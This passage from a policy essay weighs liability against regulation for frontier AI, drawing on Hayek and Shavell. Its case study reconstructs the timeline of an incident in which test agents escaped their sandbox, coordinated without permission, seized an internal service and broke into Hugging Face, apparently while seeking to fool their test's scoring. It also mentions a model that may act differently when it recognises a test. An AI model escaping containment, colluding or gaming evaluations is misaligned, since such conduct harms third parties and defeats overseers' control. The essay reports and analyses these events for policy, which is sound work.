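People draw opposite conclusions from this ignorance. Some want to release models and learn from what happens. In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argued that the market would eliminate dangerous systems because nobody would use unreliable or unsafe AI where money and reputations were at stake. Barez and colleagues argue that waiting for complete understanding would delay benefits and reduce the feedback that safety research needs. They would generally let developers release models that meet well-defined practical standards, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

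One of Ball's readers replied that it seemed sensible to accept the benefits slightly later to avoid even a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of the future. If losing control meant the death of all eight billion people, that chance would amount to 800,000 expected deaths. If a year of extra research halved the risk, the delay would save 400,000 expected lives, not counting future generations. Delaying new medicines by a year could cause more deaths than that, or far fewer. Whether waiting would save lives overall depends on the size of the risk and how much a year of research would reduce it, and nobody knows either of these.

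A pause is useful only if somebody learns something during it. Researchers could use existing models to improve the J-lens or design tests that are harder to cheat. They would learn less about abilities that appear only in models larger than any built so far.

Trial and error works for faults that a developer can undo, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update, but not for irreversible harm such as the release of a contagious pathogen. Market pressure comes too late then, because customers abandon a dangerous product only after they see the danger.

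A record of safe releases offers less reassurance than it might seem to. Suppose that developers have released twenty frontier models without a catastrophe, and that each had the same unknown chance p of causing one. The chance of such a record is

(1 − p)^20

If each release carried a 14% risk, twenty in a row would still turn out safe about 5% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, twenty safe releases therefore rule out only risks above roughly 14% per release, which is far more than anyone would accept. The calculation also overstates how much risk the safe releases rule out, because it treats every model as equally dangerous when newer ones are more capable.

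One compromise is to run small trials that developers can stop, with few users, close monitoring and no public weights. These can reveal a lot about ordinary faults, but less about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Claude may have done in the blackmail scenario. The trials must also contain any damage, which OpenAI failed to do with the models that attacked Hugging Face.

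## A worked example from 2026: who knew what when AI agents broke into other companies

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test case because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed timelines of it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full skill, and had tried to keep the agents off the open internet. The agents got online anyway, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which they thought held material about the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, which OpenAI had not meant them to be able to do, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR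 and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Anyone who wanted to stop the attack needed to know that OpenAI's models were behind it. By the four questions about holders, form, shelf life and motive, this knowledge should have been fairly easy to collect. Two companies had most of the evidence in computer logs that they could copy and send. The knowledge was useful only briefly, since the attack was over within days, and neither company had an obvious reason to welcome the publicity. Even so, for nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, nobody at either company knew whose models had done it.

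### What each company knew, day by day

The table draws on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and on Hugging Face's own accounts.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other | No known sign |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop | No known sign |
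| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, rebuild it, and resume the tests | No known sign |
| 11–13 July | Has the agents' records, but reports no alert | Security tools give separate warnings; by 13 July staff find the intrusion and cut it off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes news of the attack | Knows that AI agents did it, but not which model they used |
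| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Does not know that the customer's models were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to ExploitGym, and they begin stopping the tests | Still investigating |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Has already replaced two of them; both companies see that they are investigating one incident |
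| 21 July | Tells the public that its models were responsible | Works with OpenAI on the investigation |

Hugging Face and OpenAI date the start of the attack differently. Hugging Face's later report covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (quoted at length in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The agent spent most of the first two days preparing from other companies' machines, and OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face itself to 11 July.

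Other discrepancies are small. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while OpenAI's written report gives 17 July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) states that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's report describes these as separate events, with a team seeing the unauthorised access in May and the advice not to stop a run coming a month later.

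Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed what its staff knew in May and June. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. The admissions embarrass OpenAI, so it had little reason to invent them, but it could have left out others.

### Records that nobody read correctly in time

Hugging Face had a great deal of evidence by the time it disclosed the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, and its staff had also recovered some of the agents' own logs from a machine the agents had used outside OpenAI. The staff could work out how the agents got in and which credentials they took. They could not tell whose model it was, and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one.

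Hugging Face had also missed signs of the attack as it happened. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of its security tools produced warnings, but nobody put them together in time. About 44% of the agents' actions took place on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since promised that serious alerts will reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

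Reading the logs afterwards was difficult too. Hugging Face used AI to do in hours what would normally take days, but the first models it tried refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers. Anthropic's safeguard against attackers therefore hindered a company investigating what another developer's models had done to it.

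OpenAI had better records and more warning. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue is partly understandable, because an agent that probes a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing the test. That explanation was much weaker by 5 July, because responders had found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline. On 6 July OpenAI reported one of the flaws involved to JFrog, which makes the software, and it resumed its cyber tests the next day.

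OpenAI handled the software flaw quickly because security teams have a standard procedure for such flaws, but it had no comparable procedure for agents that cooperate without permission. The June responders had noticed that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why the messages mattered. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Gogoll described something similar in ordinary software companies, where engineers can know a fact without recognising what kind of problem it is.

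OpenAI eventually found out partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later. While going through files the agents had stored outside the company, staff found credentials for Hugging Face, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It added that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents had stored their files.

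By then each company had a clue that pointed to the other. They had been in contact three days earlier, but OpenAI had asked only about its own data, and as far as either account shows, nobody had compared logs. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion into its own systems a week before OpenAI knew of any connection.

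The companies may also have misread why the agents did it. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test answers, and OpenAI's first statement gave much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. Hugging Face could not have established this from a list of commands, because the reasoning was in OpenAI's files. Even those files did not settle the matter, because the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

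### How long other people waited

The delay before others hear of an event includes the time whoever holds the information takes to notice what happened and the time they then take to report it. The intervals below start when the event took place, except for the software flaw, where the interval starts when OpenAI's staff began investigating.

| Event | Start | Who learned of it, and when | Interval |
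|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exploit a flaw in JFrog's software | 5 July | JFrog, 6 July | 1 day |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face learns whose they were, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents break into an application hosted by Modal Labs | 9 July | The public, 28 July | 19 days |
| OpenAI staff see agents using the internet without permission | About 26 May | The public learns that staff had seen it, 26 August | About 92 days |
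| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | The public, 30 July | At least 91 days |

Hugging Face learned the truth after nine days. OpenAI took almost all of that time to make the connection, and told Hugging Face the same day it did. The 92-day delay came after staff had already noticed the unauthorised access, at about the time it happened. They either did not see its importance or did not make it public.

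The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), which attributes the break-ins to misconfigured evaluations. The dates alone do not show how long Anthropic took to notice the break-ins and how long it then took to disclose them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta has also admitted to models hacking real systems during tests. OpenAI is therefore not the only company with such failures, but three companies' admissions are little help in estimating how many cases remain unknown.

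The conclusions the public could draw also depended on which facts OpenAI released first. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement and promised more after a full review. At Black Hat on 5 August, OpenAI described how agents had first reached the internet in May. Willison's timeline of that talk omits both the team that saw this happen and the alert of 27 June. A reader relying on the timeline could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI needed better monitoring. After the August report, that reader would also have asked why staff who had seen the warnings let the work continue.

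Publishing them has exposed OpenAI to investigation and criticism. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI for computer crime. Because critics could use OpenAI's own report as evidence, lawyers may advise the next developer to publish a shorter report.

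California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but made only 27 of these incidents public. This is one side's claim, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident. If they are comparable, about two-thirds of the incidents were unknown to outsiders.

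### Scattered fragments, or a holder that failed to look

Hayek's account fits the events of 11 to 20 July well. Hugging Face could see the damage, and OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning. Other people had smaller pieces of the information. A Modal customer was running the application that the agents used as a base, and several people had left credentials exposed online without realising it. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake. No official could have listed these people in advance, let alone collected what they knew.

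But the fragments were much easier to combine than the ones Hayek's planner needs. OpenAI and Hugging Face only had to compare a few credentials and a server name, and they recognised the connection the same day they did so. By then it was too late to prevent the break-in, but the logs were still just as useful as evidence. The facts came together because one company asked another a specific question, whereas in the tin example prices bring them together.

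For the weeks before 11 July, the simpler explanation is that OpenAI had the relevant knowledge and failed to act on it. It did not need information from Hugging Face to stop the run on 27 June, or to keep its cyber tests off after 5 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI lacked a monitor rather than information held by outsiders.

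OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, because it could not measure how well a model attacks if the model refused to try. That is a good reason to remove refusals but a weaker one to go without monitoring, since software that only observes the model and alerts people need not change the result.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had reason to expect another escape, but it is less clear whether they could have predicted the target. OpenAI's records showed agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials as early as 13 May, but its report does not say that anyone had noticed this before July.

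Anyone who blames carelessness by whoever held the knowledge still has to decide who at OpenAI that was. The on-call staff knew in June that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders above them still did not know in early July. If a government had asked those leaders on 6 July whether their agents were secretly working together, they could have answered honestly and been wrong.

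## Who should decide when a few firms hold the knowledge

A government that had questioned OpenAI's leaders on 6 July would have received a wrong answer, but it would have known whom to question. Hayek's planner does not know whom to ask, because he cannot tell which shipper will hear about next week's empty hold. When a few companies have the relevant facts, the government instead faces information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows something the other does not. It can identify the companies, send them questions, search their files and punish them for lying.

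A company may gain by keeping quiet about the risks it finds. A shipper who knows that a ship has spare room profits by filling it, and the owner of the cargo benefits too. But a developer that discovers its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen may profit by releasing the model and saying nothing. It can also report the tests that went well and delay reporting the others until after the release.

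Even if a few labs hold the knowledge about frontier AI risk, that does not settle who should decide. Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the people with the knowledge would favor the labs. But a developer has less reason than a government to protect strangers from its model, because the model's price leaves out most of the losses from a catastrophe.

### Liability or regulation

A society can make companies careful mainly through liability or regulation. Under liability, each company chooses its own precautions and must compensate the people it harms. Under regulation, an authority tells companies in advance what they must do. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell named four factors that affect which works better: whether the company or the authority knows more about the danger, whether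 the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the comparison into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) that it causes harm h. Society wants the lowest total of

x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only liability minimises a different total,

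x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that victims sue, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Take the developer from the earlier example, which has $50 billion and could cause $2 trillion of damage, and suppose that victims have an even chance of suing it. The developer would take the precautions suited to a harm of $25 billion, an eightieth of the real one.

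Shavell's regulator can enforce a standard whatever a company's assets. But it can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for the average danger, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. This matters less when companies are alike. It should also matter less when there are only a handful, as in frontier AI, because the regulator can examine each one separately. Shavell's model doesn't include this advantage of concentration.

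Shavell found that combining the two methods is usually best. The authority sets a fairly modest minimum standard, and the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. But if companies can pay for very little of the harm they cause, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard. That could be true of an AI catastrophe, even if liability works well when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice.

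### The four factors in an AI catastrophe

Developers know more than any authority about what their models can do, which is a reason to prefer liability, but they may know less about other parts of the danger. Shavell considered a case in which only the regulator knows something that affects every company, while each company alone knows its own circumstances. For instance, an intelligence service might learn that a foreign state is preparing to steal models from several labs. A lab that underestimates such a threat will take too little care even if it expects to pay for all the damage, and a regulator can correct this. Neither side has an advantage on questions nobody can answer, such as how likely a catastrophe is.

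No developer could pay for the worst outcomes. An essay in Noema considers an AI system that kills a million people, and concludes that compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. In a proposal he summarised for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman would make the other frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could afford. He argues in Lawfare that the companies would then monitor one another to limit their shared exposure. A rival lab's engineers could probably judge a safety test better than most officials could. But the companies might also agree to overlook each other's faults, and even the whole industry could not compensate for billions of deaths.

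Another proposal is for an insurer to monitor developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally with one specialised insurer that they own together. The insurer could inspect developers, set conditions and charge careless ones more. But insurance can make buyers less careful, because somebody else will pay, and Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or helped customers hide information. A single insurer would at least have no rivals to undercut. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

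AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Buyers would presumably demand more interest from a developer they considered reckless. But they would first have to find out which developers were reckless, and like a regulator, they would know less about this than the developers do.

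Some victims would never sue. As Noema points out, nobody could bring a case over human extinction, or after a disaster that stopped the courts from working. After a smaller disaster, victims might not know whom to sue. Hugging Face had thousands of log entries and still took nine days to learn whose agents had attacked it. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains how courts can make up for harms that victims fail to trace. If a company pays for only one in four of the harms it causes, courts should charge it four times the damage in that one case. This cannot work for a company that cannot pay for the damage even once.

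The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this limit in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). People could sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters while the developer still exists and has money, and the damages would reflect the larger catastrophe that the developer had risked. Suppose that a developer expects to pay 5 if its model causes a catastrophe, and that half of all such models first cause a smaller accident. If a court charges 12 for the accident, the developer's expected bill for a dangerous model rises from 5 to 11. The scheme depends on how often such accidents come before catastrophes, which nobody knows.

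Lawyers also disagree about what victims should have to prove. Current American law generally requires proof that the developer was negligent, or less careful than it should have been. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* counts this requirement as one of the law's main shortcomings. Noema would treat frontier AI like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, where the law imposes strict liability and the injurer pays however careful it was. Shavell's analysis gives this some support. A company that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has too little reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Courts also struggle to judge how much research and development a company should have done.

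Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence over strict liability because negligence takes better account of benefits to other people. A model might help a university find a drug that saves thousands of lives, while the developer earns only a subscription fee. If the developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused but received so little of the benefit, it might keep a valuable model off the market. The choice of rule matters less for the largest catastrophes, because victims cannot collect from a bankrupt company under either one.

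Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors ordinarily check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). But once lawsuits begin, they consume at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive, by several estimates. There are also so few frontier developers that inspecting them would cost little compared with the potential harm. If inspecting all of them cost $1 billion a year, it would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.05 percentage points.

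For catastrophes, the only factor that clearly favours liability over regulation is that developers know their own models best. A Lawfare article on tort law likewise concludes that, if forced to choose, society should probably govern frontier AI through administrative regulation rather than lawsuits, although the article gives lawsuits a supporting role.

### A release decision in numbers

An invented example shows the value of the developer's knowledge and the harm caused by the developer's incentives. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10, all of which the developer receives. One model in ten is dangerous and, if released, causes harm of 300, of which the developer bears 5. The developer can tell which models are dangerous. A regulator has a cruder test that stops 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones.

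If the developer decides, it releases even a model it knows to be dangerous, because it gains 10 and pays 5. The average value to society is then 10 − 0.1 × 300, or −20. If the regulator decides, for every 100 models it lets through 81 of the 90 safe ones, worth 810 in total, and two of the ten dangerous ones, at a net loss of 290 each. The total value is 230, or 2.3 per model.

| Arrangement | Models released, out of 90 safe and 10 dangerous | Average value per model |
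|---|---|---|
| Developer decides and pays 5 for harm | All 100 | −20 |
| Complete ban | None | 0 |
| Regulator decides with its own test | 81 safe, 2 dangerous | 2.3 |
| Regulator decides with the developer's knowledge, truthfully handed over | 90 safe | 9 |
| Developer decides and pays more than 10 for harm | 90 safe | 9 |

The regulator's ignorance reduces the benefit to society from 9 to 2.3 per model, a loss of 6.7. The developer's poor incentives reduce it by 29. Society can obtain the full 9 either by giving the regulator the developer's knowledge or by making the developer bear the cost. But a developer with a dangerous model would lose its profit of 5 by telling the truth, so asking for its test results is unlikely to be enough.

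These results depend on the developer being able to recognise a dangerous model. If its tests are no better than the regulator's, both 9s fall to 2.3. It also takes a higher charge for harm to make the developer heed its tests. Only eight of every seventeen models that fail the test are dangerous, so the developer would still release the models that fail unless it had to pay more than about 21 for the harm. At a charge of 15, it would release everything and society would be back at −20.

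The assumption that one model in ten is dangerous is also invented, and the ranking depends on it. If fewer than about one in 230 were dangerous, letting the developer decide would be better for society, because the regulator would lose more by stopping safe models than it saved by stopping dangerous ones. If the harm were 3,000 instead of 300, regulation would be worthwhile as long as at least about one model in 2,400 were dangerous. Someone who thinks catastrophes are extremely unlikely can therefore oppose this regulator while accepting that it knows something.

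Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Suppose each release earns 10, one model in ten is dangerous, and courts impose a ruinous penalty on a developer that knowingly releases a dangerous model but a penalty of only 5 on one that never tested it. A developer that tests its models and holds back the dangerous ones earns an average of 9 per model. A developer that releases everything untested earns an average of 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 9.5, so it would rather not test, even if testing were free.

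Courts could remove this incentive by charging the developer more than 10 whether or not it had looked, as long as it could pay. Ramakrishnan considers liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate the risks properly.

### Whether governments know enough to regulate

Some followers of Hayek think no such body could do its job. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026) criticises politicians for arguing about whether Washington or the states should regulate AI before asking whether either can do so effectively. It argues that neither can, because regulators do not have the knowledge to "determine what AI should become", and even if they did, politics would gradually turn limited oversight into extensive control.

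Its author, Jeffrey Depp, is a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group. The Committee's summary of his article adds that few experts foresaw what people would do with the internet, smartphones or social media, so rules based on today's guesses about AI may prevent discoveries that nobody can yet imagine. The summary also says that he does not want a regulatory vacuum, which is hard to reconcile with the title of his companion essay, *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*.

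Depp is persuasive about benefits. The regulator in the example treats every safe model as worth 10, but one of the nine it wrongly stops might have been worth 1,000. No official could have known that, and perhaps the developer could not have either. A government that tried to choose which uses of AI to develop would face the difficulty Hayek described.

Stopping a catastrophe requires much less knowledge than deciding what AI should become. The regulator in the example has no view about the future of the technology and makes mistakes in both directions, yet it does better than an unrestrained developer. Also, if nobody can foresee how people will use a model, its developer cannot be sure the uses will be safe.

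Other writers draw milder conclusions from the same premise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* accepts that regulation can correct market failures, but argues that regulators can't know in advance whether a rule will work and fall back on rules of thumb that often lead them to regulate too much or too little. Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* quotes Hayek on how little people know about what they try to design, to argue against assuming that a diligent agency can get a rule right the first time. On this view, ignorance is a reason to make rules that an agency can revise.

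Depp's prediction about politics is separate from his argument about knowledge. A law that covers only catastrophic risks could still become broader, as he fears. Legislators can make this harder by defining the risks narrowly and setting an expiry date, though a later legislature could remove both limits.

### Covering a few large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, share part of Depp's premise, writing that the government lacks technical expertise. To give it fewer companies to understand, they propose rules for the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, which they estimate at five to ten in the United States. A company's annual spending on AI research or computing power could determine whether the rules apply to it.

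The usual alternative is to regulate models above a certain size. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers largely by using more computing power on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Counting the calculations is also difficult, because somebody has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the work of producing artificial training data. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever method kept them under the limit.

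Rules that apply to a whole company can also cover problems that arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law requiring checks only on models about to go on sale would have applied too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to examine a developer's procedures as well as its models, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for sabotage by its own staff. An official can check whether a company investigates alerts without having to predict what a model will do.

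A spending threshold would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. An American law might also have little effect on Chinese developers whose open-weight models people download abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the rules should require, so their proposal could lead to anything from publishing documents to getting permission for each release. They argue that the main task for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. This is sensible while nobody can say how dangerous the models are, but a government also needs the power to act if it learns that one is dangerous.

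### Overseers that compete

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, looks outside government for the expertise, arguing that a single central regulator would adapt too slowly. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

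Ball draws partly on Hayek, who distinguished an order based on agreed procedures from one that aims at a particular goal. If nobody yet knows the best way to oversee a lab, several overseers can try different methods, and others can copy the ones that work. Private bodies might also find it easier than a ministry to pay the salaries that AI researchers command.

Competition works well when customers want the quality they pay for, but a developer that buys a certificate may mainly want the legal protection. It would then prefer an overseer that asks few questions. Suppose a lenient certifier in the earlier example never stops a safe model and catches half of the dangerous ones. Developers would prefer it to the regulator, which stops a tenth of their safe models. But the average value to society would be −5.5, which is worse than a complete ban.

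Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the certifiers. Officials would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare them, because they would have to tell strict certifiers from lenient ones. Hayek identified the same problem in selecting experts. Officials could also learn little about rare catastrophes from a certifier's clean record.

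The protection from lawsuits also removes some of the developer's reason to prevent misuse, although it would not cover an attack that a model carried out by itself during a test. Developers with the most worrying models could decline to take part. Competing bodies could still be useful testers if a public authority kept the power to stop a release and certified developers remained liable for the harm they could afford to pay for.

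### Capture and concealment

A public authority may come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. Capture is more likely when the companies know more than the regulator, because officials then rely on them to explain the technology, recruit staff from them, and may hope to work for them later. Even slight leniency can do a lot of damage. In the example, if lobbying reduced the share of dangerous models that the regulator stops from 80% to 70%, the average value would fall from 2.3 to −0.6.

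Capture can also make rules too strict for newcomers. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies and suppress experiments. A safety team that costs $20 million a year is a minor expense for a company that spends billions, but it would ruin most start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would spare the start-ups, but the regulator would then deal regularly with the same few companies, which can coordinate their lobbying far more easily than thousands could.

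Companies can weaken a rule by obscuring what they know, as tobacco companies did. According to Bommasani and colleagues, strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, including a 1954 study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public, they stressed uncertainty (one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product") and paid for research organisations that would call for further study.

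In 1966, the United States first required a warning on cigarette packets, a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this instead of a stronger warning, and they opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on each packet. Weaker federal rules also overrode states' efforts to do more. The companies therefore benefited from the regulation, because it was milder than what they might otherwise have faced.

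Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents. In 1998, the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years. Liability made the industry pay, but more than four decades after evidence of harm appeared. Liability could work that late because the companies and most of their customers were still around, which nobody can assume after an AI catastrophe.

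Oil companies had a similar advantage over the public. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and expected concentrations to increase by 25% by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company called such projections speculative. An engineer warned the Institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published a booklet that promoted more use of fossil fuels and played down the danger.

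Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Many frontier developers have called for transparency and published plans for handling dangerous models, and some warn about catastrophe more loudly than their critics. Regulation can also succeed when an industry resists it. Carmakers opposed compulsory seat belts, but the United States required them in new cars from 1968, and the belts have since saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful.

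In one respect, an AI developer could hide a danger more easily than the tobacco and oil companies could, because nobody outside a lab can test an unreleased model until the lab gives them access. Independent scientists could study smokers and the atmosphere without the companies' permission, as the American Cancer Society did when it counted deaths in 1954, and they reached the same conclusions as the companies.

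## How to get the knowledge to those who need it

Labs mostly decide who may examine their unreleased models and internal records. Hayek weighed giving a central authority the scattered facts against giving individuals the extra facts they need. For frontier AI, the first approach means getting test results and records from a few developers to a regulator. The second means, for example, telling a hospital which of its servers a new model can break into, early enough for a technician to act. Most of the laws and promises of 2025 and 2026 take the first approach.

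### Published plans

California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The developer in the earlier example could earn a thousand times as much by releasing a model early, so embarrassment probably deters companies more than the fine does.

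New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), a developer will have to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It will also have to publish a report on each new model by the time the model is released.

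Anyone can learn from these documents which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what result would make it add safeguards, but not whether staff followed the plan on a given day. A false account may come to light only when it conflicts with another record. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers, describe a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, which hit a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a full account. When investors sued, the court compared the two versions and let key claims go ahead.

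The new AI laws will produce many more records that people can compare in this way. But Pao and colleagues also advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public, because a court is less likely to measure such language against an official definition. A company that follows this advice will publish less that outsiders can check.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on disclosure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, is far more worried about catastrophe than Dean Ball, but the two made a joint proposal in 2024. They wanted developers to tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new ability, publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, publish their arguments that models are safe, and protect whistleblowers. Unlike a report at release, the first measure would cover internal-only models, such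 as the one behind OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. Sceptics would also benefit, since evidence of slow progress would weaken the case for stricter rules.

Some facts are too dangerous to publish. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the public should probably know that, but not which questions produced the instructions. The RAISE Act handles this by requiring confidential reports as well as public ones. Developers will normally have to send the state a confidential summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months.

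Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence than attack methods, because leaking them mainly hurts the company rather than the public. But they are hard to separate from evidence about risk. For example, how a developer trained a model may be both the developer's most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model cheats. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes a person familiar with the labs' past dealings as saying that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A regulator bound to secrecy could see such evidence without giving it to competitors.

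### Incident reports

Incident reports cover particular events, which a published plan cannot. The main laws set very different deadlines.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The state | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 55 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

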